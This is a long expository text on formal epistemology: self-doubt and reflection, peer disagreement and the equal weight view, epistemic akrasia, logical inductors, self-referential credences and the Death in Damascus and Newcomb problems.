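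According to Briggs, expecting to reason badly doesn't necessarily make a person's beliefs incoherent. Bas van Fraassen had argued that someone who violates the reflection principle will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose her money, which is usually taken as a sign of incoherence. Briggs replies that such bets can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. If a woman's credences don't add up, the bets she accepts lose money in every possible situation. If she only suspects that her credences don't add up, a bookmaker can still construct a losing set of bets, but the same bets would make money in some situations where her credences were different and she would have turned them down. This self-doubt resembles believing that it is raining and also that one doesn't believe it, since both could be true but nobody could believe both and be right about everything.

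Self-doubt is sometimes accurate. A pilot who expects to miscalculate at high altitude understands something about hypoxia, and she would be worse informed without the doubt. By contrast, someone who violates conditionalization accepts bets that lose in every situation, if she can't be mistaken about her evidence, so her fault under Briggs's test is incoherence.

### When the experts reject the rule

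The calibration rule runs into trouble when the pilot applies it to her belief in the rule itself. Suppose that, before the flight, she discusses it with philosophers who are as good at judging such matters as she is. Half of them reject it and say that a rational person trusts her own reading of the data. Since people who think carefully about this question seem to be right about half the time, the rule tells her to be only 50% confident in the rule. If she now gives each side's advice equal weight, her credence that the fuel will last should be

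(0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.95) = 0.775.

But the rule gives a credence of 0.6, so she breaks it if she moves to 0.775. If she stays at 0.6, her credence is lower than the one she expects to be rational.

Conciliatory views of disagreement face the same problem. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defended a strong version called the equal weight view. On this view, someone should give the conclusions of an epistemic peer, an equally good judge of the question, the same weight as her own. He argued that rejecting the view would absurdly allow a person to conclude that she was a better judge than her adviser merely by noting each disagreement and assuming that the adviser had made most of the mistakes.

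The equal weight view applies to much of philosophy, because philosophers often disagree. Christensen cites David Bourget's analysis of a 2020 survey of philosophers, which found that someone is likely to disagree with a randomly chosen philosopher on about half of a hundred questions. There are no large schools of thought whose members might all be right because they were well taught, so a philosopher who is right about most of these questions must be either very lucky or exceptionally talented. It would be immodest to assume either about oneself. But the equal weight view is also disputed. Weatherson, who rejects it, observes that some of his friends believe it and others don't, so anyone who follows it has a reason to give it up.

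Elga came to think that this refutes conciliatory views as they stand. *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?* (Littlejohn, 2019) quotes his argument at length. It concerns two consumer magazines. The first tells readers to buy only toaster X, but also says that the magazine itself is worthless and that they should follow the second, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of the first magazine's advice. Elga concluded that no method of forming beliefs can coherently recommend a competing method over itself. He therefore proposed a partly conciliatory view, on which people give ground in disagreements about many things, but not about disagreement itself.

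This looks like special pleading, and Elga anticipated the complaint. A magazine's editors can't present their toaster ratings as good and also claim that a magazine with contrary ratings is better. They are "forced to rate ourselves #1 in order to be consistent" with their other ratings, so they are not making an arbitrary exception.

The reply works for magazines, but it proves less about rules of belief than Elga needs. The same argument could exempt a rule of never giving way to anyone. Consistency might explain why a conciliatory philosopher must exempt her own rule once she has adopted it, but it gives her no reason to think that she adopted the right one. Christensen adds that people arrive at theories of disagreement by the same kind of thinking that leads them to other philosophical theories. If the opposition of many experts should shake someone's confidence in those other theories,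 it is hard to see why it shouldn't shake her confidence in her theory of disagreement. Bogardus has suggested in defence that people have a special rational insight into the truth of the equal weight view, but opponents of the view could presumably claim an insight of their own.

Elga also drew on David Lewis's test of immodesty, but Christensen and Littlejohn both point out that the test concerns a method's estimate of its own accuracy, not how confident its user is that the method is the rational one. The pilot can doubt that the calibration rule is the correct account of rationality without expecting a pilot who ignores the thin air to do better.

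### Following a rule while doubting it

Littlejohn denies that the conciliatory view resembles the self-critical magazine. He considers a simple version, on which someone who disagrees with a peer should suspend judgement. This applies to disagreements about the view itself, but she can suspend judgement about the view and still suspend judgement in her other disagreements. He compares her to lovers who, in a remark by the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, may kiss without thinking of the common good and still serve it.

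Elga also argued that someone who becomes more confident in a rival rule should begin to change how she responds to disagreement. This step took the pilot from 0.6 to 0.775. Littlejohn objects that people shouldn't always follow whatever rule they believe in, since some beliefs about rationality are absurd. A more careful principle forbids only the combination of believing that one ought to follow another rule and failing to follow it. To use this principle against the conciliatory view, Elga needs a case in which someone rationally comes to believe that she ought to follow a rival rule.

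According to Littlejohn, the principle rules that case out if conciliating really is required. Someone who believes she ought not to conciliate must either act on that belief and violate the requirement, or conciliate anyway and end up with the combination the principle forbids. She can avoid both only by giving up the belief, so it can't be one she ought to have. Some philosophers hold instead that what rationality requires of a person depends on what she rationally believes it requires. If so, there is no fixed requirement to conciliate, and Elga's objection is unnecessary.

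This frees the conciliatory view of contradiction, but if the pilot keeps Elga's principle, she has to say that it was never rational for her to become half confident in the opposing view, however many good judges held it. That is close to the exemption Elga wanted, and Littlejohn accepts that it may be right to be dogmatic about not being dogmatic. He also leaves open the alternative of dropping the principle. The pilot can then rationally doubt the calibration rule and still stay at 0.6.

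Christensen takes this second way. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* describes self-undermining as an uncomfortable but natural consequence of reflecting on one's own imperfections, because such reflection makes epistemic ideals conflict. For example, someone may prove a theorem correctly and then learn that she was probably confused at the time. If she takes this seriously, she will doubt the theorem while still believing premises that entail it. On this account, the discomfort of the pilot's position doesn't show that the calibration rule is false.

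In 2021 Christensen argued that the standard self-defeat objections rely on a ban on epistemic akrasia, and that there are good reasons to doubt the ban. Epistemic akrasia is believing in a way that one considers irrational. His defence appealed to accuracy, as Sophie Horowitz's had in 2014. The philosophy student Modini also appealed to accuracy, after senior students had persuaded her that tempering her opinions was irrational.

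In his 2026 paper, Christensen gives up this justification but keeps the conclusion. He imagines another student, Armod, who was 95% confident of his answer to a disputed question and moved to 75% when he learned how the experts were divided. The senior students convince Armod that the change was irrational, and also convince him to measure inaccuracy by plain distance from the truth, the score that favours certainty over an honest credence. By that measure, he expects an error of 0.375 from his present credence and only 0.275 from his old one. Armod can't defend his lower credence on grounds of accuracy, but Christensen thinks it is still just as reasonable, because rationality doesn't require anyone to have the credence that this measure favours.

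Christensen now says that evidence of irrationality calls for a change of mind only when it is also evidence of some more specific failing. Suppose a man does a calculation while short of oxygen, learns about his condition and refuses to become less confident in the answer. He is irrational, and would be just as irrational without a concept of rationality, because he knows that hypoxic people often get their sums wrong. Armod has learned only that his credence breaks the senior students' rule about trusting one's own mind. That gives him no reason to change his credence, just as learning that a die is red would give him no reason to change his opinion about how it will land.

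This distinction lets the pilot stay at 0.6, because she learned on the ground only that philosophers disagree about the word "rational", which has no bearing on how often hypoxic pilots miscalculate their fuel. If the philosophers had shown her flight records in which pilots who trusted their own calculations did better than pilots who allowed for the thin air, she would have to revise the 60% figure under the calibration rule itself. So Christensen's defence covers objections that are purely about what rationality is, but many real objections to conciliatory views also make claims about which habits lead to the truth.

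### The dispute over akrasia

Horowitz's example shows why akrasia usually seems irrational. A sleepy detective named Sam concludes that Lucy is the thief, then learns that when he is tired he is almost always wrong about which suspect the evidence supports. If he stays confident that Lucy did it while admitting that his evidence probably doesn't support this, he has to regard his evidence as misleading and himself as lucky to have misread it. Christensen agrees that Sam is irrational, but thinks Sam's record of mistakes is enough to explain why, without a general ban on akrasia.

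Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, sorts the main positions by what someone should do when she has reasoned correctly to a belief but gets a credible warning that she hasn't. On defeat views, the warning destroys her justification, so she should give up the belief. On Michael Titelbaum's right-reason view, nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so she should reject the misleading warning. Level-splitters, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, think she may be justified both in keeping the belief and in thinking that she isn't justified in keeping it.

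If the pilot has in fact calculated correctly, defeat views favour a credence of 0.6 and the right-reason view favours 0.95. A level-splitter could let her stay at 0.95 while doubting that 0.95 is justified. Christensen defends a different mismatch, in which she lowers her credence to 0.6 and doubts the rule she followed in doing so.

Littlejohn uses a result of Kevin Dorst's to show why the two levels can differ. If believing a claim requires evidence that supports it to at least 0.8, someone's evidence might make it 90% probable that she has such support. If she may be uncertain about what her evidence supports, it follows only that her evidence supports the claim to at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which may fall short of the 0.8 she needs. She can therefore have good evidence that she ought to believe something when she ought not to. Hume's regress uses the same multiplication, but here the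 product is only a lower limit on the support.

Lasonen-Aarnio nonetheless thinks that people who ignore a credible warning are open to criticism, even if the belief they keep is justified. They display a disposition to ignore such warnings, most of which are correct. It would be better to ignore only the misleading ones, but Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that people can normally do this, since they would need to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to detect.

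Agolli argues that some AI agents could do better by keeping certain conclusions they judge to be unjustified. The process that decides which conclusions an agent keeps may use signs of sound reasoning that are unavailable to the process that judges whether those conclusions are justified. Suppose the second process rejects 100 conclusions, of which 70 are false and 30 are true. An agent that always defers to it drops all of them. If the first process can pick out 20 of the true ones while letting through only 5 of the false ones, the agent may do better by keeping those 25, even though it still judges them to be unjustified. Whether the agent should defer depends on how reliable its self-assessment is when the two processes disagree, not on how reliable it is overall. Only testing can show whether an actual system has this ability and whether the ability is good enough to beat simple deference.

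### Whether an accurate believer can doubt herself

The accuracy arguments for conditionalization create another problem, because they leave an ideal agent with very little to doubt. Carr considers the view that every norm of rational belief follows from the effective pursuit of accuracy. She assumes that an ideal agent knows how to measure accuracy, knows which decision rule to use in pursuing it, and sees everything that follows from what she knows. Pettigrew, for instance, argues that initial credences should make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be, and that this requires spreading them evenly over the most specific possibilities. If he is right, an ideal agent can work this out, so she can't be unsure which prior is rational. She can deduce the rational update rule in the same way.

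She might still be uncertain what her evidence is, but Schoenfield's result seems to exclude that as well. In Carr's version of Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock example, Jane can tell the time only to within a minute. If the clock reads 4:21, she learns that it reads 4:20, 4:21 or 4:22. Each of the clock's 720 settings would give her a different set of three. Schoenfield's rule, which maximizes expected accuracy, makes her certain which set she has learned. She can then infer that the time is exactly 4:21, even though the example assumes that her eyesight isn't that precise.

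Carr blames the way Greaves and Wallace set up the choice between update rules. In an ordinary decision, an act has a value only in situations where the agent performs it. Accuracy theorists instead score a set of credences in every possible situation, including those where the agent has different credences. Greaves and Wallace do the same, but they still let the situation fix what evidence the agent responds to. Carr separates the two, so each possibility pairs a state of the world with a piece of evidence to respond to. If Jane initially treats all the relevant pairs as equally likely, the most accurate plan gives each of the three times a credence of 1/3, which leaves her only 1/3 confident that her evidence is what it is.

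The repair is incomplete, as Carr acknowledges. It is unclear what a credence in one of these pairs means, and the results depend on how the agent divides her prior among them. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and the agent will learn either that the fourth is false or that the first is false. If she learns that the fourth is false, ordinary conditionalization gives each of the other three 1/3. If she instead uses Carr's method and splits each state's prior evenly among the pieces of evidence compatible with it, the first state gets 1/2 and the second and third get 1/4 each. This agrees with Gallow's rule, but a different split would give different numbers.

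The method also doesn't address doubts about priors or update rules. Carr says that the accuracy approach may be unable to handle these doubts, and that this might ultimately be a reason to reject it. The method doesn't help the pilot either, because she knows what her instruments read and is unsure only whether she has done the arithmetic correctly. Carr's ideal agent could never have that doubt.

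## Learning from one's own calculations

The pilot is unsure of her arithmetic, but the laws of probability don't allow that kind of doubt. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every logically possible case, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A claim can't be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation. A perfect Bayesian therefore knows every digit of pi before calculating, an ability philosophers call logical omniscience.

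Conditionalization can't help someone who lacks this ability learn by thinking, so that kind of learning needs another account. If a theorem already has probability 1, conditionalizing on it means dividing by 1, which changes nothing. If she has wrongly given the theorem probability 0, the rule is undefined when she proves it.

### Making room for ignorance of logic

The statistician Leonard Savage complained that a person asked to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking took up this complaint in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). He proposed that a person's credences should respect what she knows about logic, rather than everything that is true about logic. Until she learns that the digit is a 7, she may treat 3 as a real possibility.

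The betting argument for the laws of probability fits this weaker requirement better than the original one. Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, noted that a bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the bettor doesn't. The patient who planned to overreact to his test would have lost even to a bookmaker who knew no more than he did, whereas a bettor who loses to someone who has secretly computed the digit shows only that he didn't know it.

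I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thought alone. Chess was one of his examples. The position on the board determines the result of perfect play, but a player's probability that White wins can change with every line she analyses.

The same gap causes what philosophers of science call the problem of old evidence. On the classical Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a theory T for someone if P(T | E) is greater than P(T). In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that this gives the wrong answer about Mercury. Einstein had long been certain of the planet's odd orbit when he derived it from general relativity, so P(E) = 1 and P(T | E) equals P(T). On this account, the orbit couldn't confirm his theory at all.

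Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, replied that Einstein did learn something new, namely that his theory entails the orbit. Garber treats "T entails E" as an extra sentence whose probability can be below 1. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.2, and thinks there is a 60% chance that it entails the orbit if the theory is true and a 30% chance if it is false. When she completes the derivation, conditionalizing on the entailment raises the theory's probability to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or one third.

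This shows that a derivation can confirm a theory, but the result depends on the 60% and the 30%, and it is unclear why she should have those opinions. In 2015 Hartmann and Fitelson, and separately Sprenger, proposed more general versions, in which the theory may explain the evidence without entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or under-motivated. Timing is also a problem, because a physicist today may have learned about the orbit and the derivation in the same lecture years ago, and she still counts the orbit as evidence for the theory.

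Hacking and Garber both allow someone to be uncertain about logic, but they say little about how uncertain she should be. Before computing the digit, she could have a credence of 0.999 that it is a 7 without breaking any of their rules.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues address this with a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises its probabilities each day. The reasoner has access to a deductive process, which is a program that publishes theorems over time. For example, the program might start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and by day n have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The program is reliable but slow, so the reasoner should assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before the program proves or disproves them.

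The reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at whatever prices it posts.

A trader is a strategy for placing orders each day based on the prices so far. Suppose that a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share in Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, costs 98 cents. A trader that uses some arithmetic and treats Goldbach's conjecture as overpriced might buy four shares in the first sentence, sell three in the second and sell one in the third, at a net cost of $2.47.

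The time a trader spends working out its strategy for day n may grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change never makes it jump from buying to selling.

If the market kept "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day. The trader would have risked only a limited sum by the time the proof appeared. After that, every 50-cent share would be worth $1, so the trader's profits would grow without limit. Each day, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far. They say the trader exploits the market if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit.

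A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the process publishes "A or B", those shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining case.

A logical inductor is any market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. This condition, called the logical induction criterion, is weaker than the traditional demand that nobody can guarantee a profit against the reasoner, because it excludes traders who need too much computing time and allows the others to win a limited amount.

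### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm has to resist infinitely many traders, but the method is easier to see with one. The algorithm has the trader's strategy, so it can calculate what the trader would order at any set of prices. From these orders, we can define a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, anything the trader buys costs $1 and anything it sells brings in $0, so it can't profit, whatever turns out to be true.

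The algorithm searches by brute force for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gains therefore stay below $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on.

To handle every trader at once, the algorithm combines them into a single firm. The kth trader on its list joins on day k. For each whole number b, the firm includes a version of that trader with a budget of b dollars, and scales down any order that could take that version's total losses beyond b dollars. The firm weights this version's orders by 2^(−k−b).

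The budgets prevent one trader's losses from cancelling out another's profits. A version with budget b loses at most b dollars, so the firm's weighted losses add up to at most $2. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted versions could too. A fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited, so the whole firm would make an unlimited profit. But the algorithm sets its prices so that the firm can never gain as much as $1.

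### A far digit of pi

Consider a list of sentences, each stating that a particular digit of pi is even. The positions of the digits grow so quickly that the process can't compute each digit until long after the reasoner has to price the sentence about it. If no efficient trader can pick out sentences on the list that are true more often or less often than half the time, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.5. If the price kept returning to 0.6, a trader could repeatedly sell shares worth 50 cents on average for 60 cents. For sentences stating that the digit is a 7, the price approaches 0.1 under similar assumptions.

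Suppose that for one of the digits, the price of "the digit is even" is 0.5 on day 1,000, and on day 50,000 the process finds that the digit is an 8. If the price stayed at 0.5, a trader could make a safe 50 cents a day by buying shares. So the price must move towards 1, while the price of "the digit is a 7" moves from about 0.1 towards 0. The reasoner has learned from a calculation, without observing anything new in the outside world.

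Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. The price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n approaches 1, even if the program won't finish running on that input for centuries. The prices of the three separate outputs approach a total of 1, even when nothing indicates which is correct. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of this work, gives the intuition that if prices failed to reflect a pattern that an efficient method could find, a trader could use that method to make money.

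Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

### Changing credences without conditionalizing

When a logical inductor's price for a sentence moves from 0.5 towards 1 after a new theorem, the change need not follow conditionalization. Prices can change because traders have had more time to compute, even if the deductive process has published nothing relevant. They can also rise from 0, which is impossible under conditionalization.

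An inductor's prices on a given day may be too incoherent for the rule to make sense. On day 17, the price of "A and B" might be 0.12 while the price of B is 0.01. Dividing the first by the second would make A 1,200% probable given B, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 1.

Even so, conditional prices are useful. Conditioning each day's prices in a logical inductor on a new axiom produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. The same method works for adding empirical information. But this result compares two whole sequences of prices, so it doesn't imply that Tuesday's prices equal Monday's prices conditioned on whatever the process published on Tuesday.

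Philosophers had already considered credences that change without conditionalization. Richard Jeffrey gave the example of a man who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. His credence that it is violet falls from 0.4 to 0.05, but he doesn't become certain of its colour, so he has learned no proposition on which he could conditionalize. Jeffrey's rule for such cases is

P_new(H) = Σ_i P(H | E_i) × P_new(E_i),

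where the E_i are the possible colours. If the man thinks the cloth has an 80% chance of selling when it is violet and a 40% chance otherwise, his credence that it will sell falls from 0.56 to 0.42.

Jeffrey's rule assumes that the glimpse leaves the conditional credences unchanged. A calculation can change those too. Einstein's derivation changed his view of what to expect if general relativity was true. On Jeffrey's wider view, which he called "radical probabilism", learning needn't start from anything certain, and no single rule has to govern every reasonable change of credence.

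Brian Skyrms asked what coherence requires when learning is a "black box", where a person has credences today and will have others tomorrow but has no rule that connects them. His condition is the stronger version of the reflection principle, which says that her credence today, on the supposition that she will have a particular credence tomorrow, should equal that later credence. This limits what she may expect of her own learning but leaves open how the learning works.

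Logical inductors come to satisfy a similar condition approximately. Today's price approaches the price the inductor expects at a chosen later date. If it priced a share at 50 cents while expecting the price to average 60 cents next week, a trader could buy now and sell then. The inductor can still expect the price to move. For the far digit of pi, it may be confident that the price will end up near $0 or near $1, but if it considers the two equally likely, the average is still 50 cents.

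An inductor's prices also become coherent in the limit, where every theorem has a price of 1, every refutable sentence has a price of 0, and the remaining prices obey the laws of probability. On any particular day, the prices are only approximately coherent, and only with respect to logical relationships that the traders have had time to find.

### Whether an inductor trusts itself

Sentences of arithmetic can describe computer programs, and a logical inductor can be a program, so some of the sentences it prices are about its own prices, and it becomes accurate about these. For example, it can price the statement that its price for some sentence on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7. Its price for this statement approaches 1 if the day-n price is clearly inside that range and 0 if it is clearly outside. The inductor can be uncertain near the edges of the range, but this uncertain zone shrinks over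 time.

It also comes to trust its later beliefs. The self-trust theorem implies, roughly, that

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≥ p.

An inductor that now gives a conjecture a low probability would still give it at least 0.95 conditional on later assigning it a probability above 0.95. It assumes that it would have a good reason for the change.

The pilot shouldn't trust her later self in this way, because she expects thin air to distort her reasoning. The theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it applies to later prices from a market that no efficient trader can exploit, which excludes the lasting damage that would justify self-doubt. A logical inductor's trust in itself is therefore no model for an agent that expects its reasoning to deteriorate.

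A market can also easily have this kind of self-trust without being accurate. If it fixed every price at 0.5 forever, it would always predict that its later prices will match its current ones, but traders would exploit it as soon as the process published some theorems. A logical inductor's prices must also fit the theorems. For example, among sentences that the process can settle and that the inductor prices near 0.8, about 80% turn out to be true, provided that this proportion converges.

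A record of past mistakes can be misleading. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each group are all true if a particular remote digit of pi is even, and all false otherwise. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 0.5. After a group of a billion true sentences, her record looks terrible because almost every sentence she gave 0.5 has turned out to be true, but she had no better way to set those probabilities.

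An inductor can also come to trust the axioms it reasons from. Kurt Gödel showed that if axioms like those of Peano arithmetic are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency. A logical inductor based on such axioms still becomes confident that no proof of a contradiction exists up to any length given by a computable function, however fast the function grows. The probability it assigns to there being no contradiction at any length converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute that claim.

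### Sentences about their own probability

A sentence can state that its own price on day n is below 0.5. At a price of 0.3, the sentence is true and its shares are underpriced, while at 0.7 it is false and they are overpriced. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, no price would be stable. This is one reason the rules require orders to vary continuously with price.

A logical inductor prices such sentences closer and closer to 0.5 as n grows. The price may be slightly above or below 0.5, but no efficient trader can consistently tell which. In an illustration from Garrabrant and colleagues, a friend with a precise brain scanner asks a woman how confident she is that, at ten tomorrow morning, her confidence in this very claim will be below 80%. Becoming more confident gives her a reason to be less confident, and vice versa. She ends up so close to 80% that she can't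 tell whether the scanner will show a reading above or below it.

The self-trust theorem has to allow for these sentences. If the later price will be exactly 0.5, the sentence about that price is false, so an inductor that supposes this gives the sentence a low probability instead of deferring to its later self. If the inductor supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5.

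Michael Caie argued in 2013 that sentences of this sort show that a rational agent sometimes shouldn't have coherent credences. Suppose an agent always knows her own credences. She can't have a coherent credence in the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 0.5". If her credence is 0.5 or more, she knows the sentence is false, so coherence requires a credence of 0. If her credence is below 0.5, she knows the sentence is true, so coherence requires a credence of 1.

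Accuracy also seems to favour incoherence. Her credence determines whether the sentence is true, so she can work out the squared error of each pair of credences in advance:

| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | The sentence is | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | false | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |

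No coherent pair has an error below 0.50, but the incoherent pair in the last row has an error of 0.25. Greaves and Wallace's accuracy theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that an agent's beliefs don't affect the facts they are about.

In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that a fully coherent assignment of probabilities can cover sentences about that same assignment. Whenever one of its probabilities lies strictly between two fractions, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. It gives Caie's kind of sentence a probability of exactly 0.5, but it can't give probability 1 to the statement that this probability is exactly 0.5, since it would then have to give the sentence itself probability 0. It can give probability 1 only to the statement that the probability lies within any given distance of 0.5, however small. The proof shows that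 such an assignment exists but doesn't provide a way to compute one.

Logical inductors are computable, but their coherence and self-knowledge are only approximate at any given time. Both approaches avoid Caie's conclusion by giving up exact knowledge of one's own credences. That seems a small loss for a limited reasoner, who could hardly have such knowledge anyway. But it doesn't refute Caie if an ideal agent must have exact self-knowledge.

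Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues instead that a rational agent should suspend judgement about such a sentence. A logical inductor can't do this, since it has to set a price for every sentence, and a price of 0.5 commits it to particular bets.

### Guarantees without a deadline

The guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the long run. For any margin of error, the prices on a suitable list of sentences eventually stay within it, but the criterion does not limit how long this takes. The same is true of self-knowledge and self-trust, so a logical inductor may badly misjudge its own prices for a very long time before it learns how they work.

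The criterion also allows terrible early beliefs. Changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion, so someone could set every price to 0 for the first million days and the market would still be a logical inductor. An agent that must act on day 1,000 therefore can't rely on its prices that day merely because they come from a logical inductor.

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. It keeps refining its prices regardless of which sentences matter to anyone or how much computation this takes. It would not help Savage's bettor decide whether a digit of pi is worth computing before she risks her money.

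## Treating one's own choice as evidence

The woman in the brain-scanner example had trouble settling on a level of confidence because becoming more confident gave her a reason to be less confident. A choice can be unstable in the same way if someone else has predicted it. As a person leans towards one option, she learns something about the prediction, which can make the other option look better.

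### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard example in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where the man will be and written that city in his appointment book. If the man is in the city Death wrote down, he dies.

Suppose that the prediction is right 90% of the time whichever city the man chooses, that survival is worth 100 to him, and that the trip costs him 10. Let q be his probability that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. Nothing he does now can change the book, so causal decision theory uses this same probability to evaluate both cities:

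Aleppo: 100 × (0.9 − 0.8q) − 10 = 80 − 80q

Damascus: 100 × (0.1 + 0.8q) = 10 + 80q

If he is sure that he will stay, Aleppo is worth 80 and Damascus only 10, so he should go. If he is sure that he will go, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 90, so he should stay. Leaning toward either city makes the other the better choice until q, his probability of going, reaches 0.4375, where both cities are worth 45.

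Evidential decision theory avoids this instability. Given that he goes, Death is probably in Aleppo, and going is worth 0. Given that he stays, Death is probably in Damascus, and staying is worth 10. The man therefore stays, whatever q is, which saves him the journey. But once he has decided to stay, he believes that he would probably survive if he left.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory, proposed a test for this kind of conflict in 1983. He distinguished a decision from the act it selects, since someone can decide to leave and then fail to. A decision is ratifiable if the act it selects still looks at least as good as the alternatives, assuming the agent has made that decision. Neither of the man's options is ratifiable, because if he has decided on Aleppo, Damascus looks better, and vice versa.

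Ratifiable decisions aren't always profitable. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a woman can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if he expected her to take it alone. If she has decided to take one box, she thinks the million is there and that she could add $1,000 to it by taking both, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, but if she decides on it, she should expect the opaque box to be empty.

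### Where deliberation comes to rest

Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of her own acts. In one of his models, she compares each act with the average value of what she is currently inclined to do, then shifts probability towards any act that beats this average. When Aleppo looks better, the man's new probability of going is

new q = (kq + c) / (k + c),

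where c is the amount by which Aleppo beats the average and k measures how cautiously he changes his mind. Suppose k is 100 and he starts with q at 0.1. Aleppo is worth 72 and Damascus 18, so the average is 23.4 and c is 48.6. His probability of going rises to about 0.39. After he recalculates, it rises to 0.42, then to 0.43, and it eventually settles at 0.4375.

Frank Arntzenius defended a related view in 2008. He held that when a rational agent finishes deliberating, the probabilities she assigns to her acts should give her no reason to continue. These probabilities are her degrees of confidence that she will perform each act, so she can have them without tossing a coin to choose.

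But a man who is 43.75% confident that he will ride to Aleppo hasn't yet chosen a city. James Joyce, a defender of the causal theory, replies that once the man has used all the evidence his deliberation provides, he may pick either city. If he picks Aleppo, then as soon as he mounts his camel he has strong evidence that Death is there, and Damascus looks better again. Joyce doesn't think this later regret makes the choice irrational. Isaac Levi rejected the model because he thought an agent can't assign probabilities to her own options while still deciding between them.

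The value of 45 is also misleading. If Death's prediction is 90% reliable whichever city the man chooses, he survives one time in ten. A man who goes to Aleppo 43.75% of the time averages 10 − 4.375 = 5.625, while one who always stays averages 10. The causal theory values each city at 45 at the resting point only because it leaves out the link between the man's final act and the entry in Death's book.

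The resting point is more useful against a predictor who can't foresee how a coin will land. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which Death knows how likely the man is to choose each city but not which one he will choose. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, with no penalty for travel. A man who always chooses the same city gets 0, while one who tosses a fair coin averages 5. No policy does better, and in this version randomizing is a decision he can carry out.

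### Knowing one's own reasons

An act can also be evidence about the agent herself. In the smoking lesion case, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also causes cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A woman who enjoys smoking wonders whether to quit. Because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, the evidential theory seems to imply that she should quit, even though quitting can't protect her from cancer.

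According to the "tickle defence", she already has the relevant evidence. Suppose half of all people have a craving for cigarettes. Of those with the craving, 80% have the lesion and 90% smoke. Of those without it, 10% have the lesion and 10% smoke. If the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, 73% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 17% of non-smokers. But the woman has noticed her craving (the "tickle"), so her probability of having the lesion is 80% whether she smokes or not. Smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so under the evidential theory she can smoke for enjoyment.

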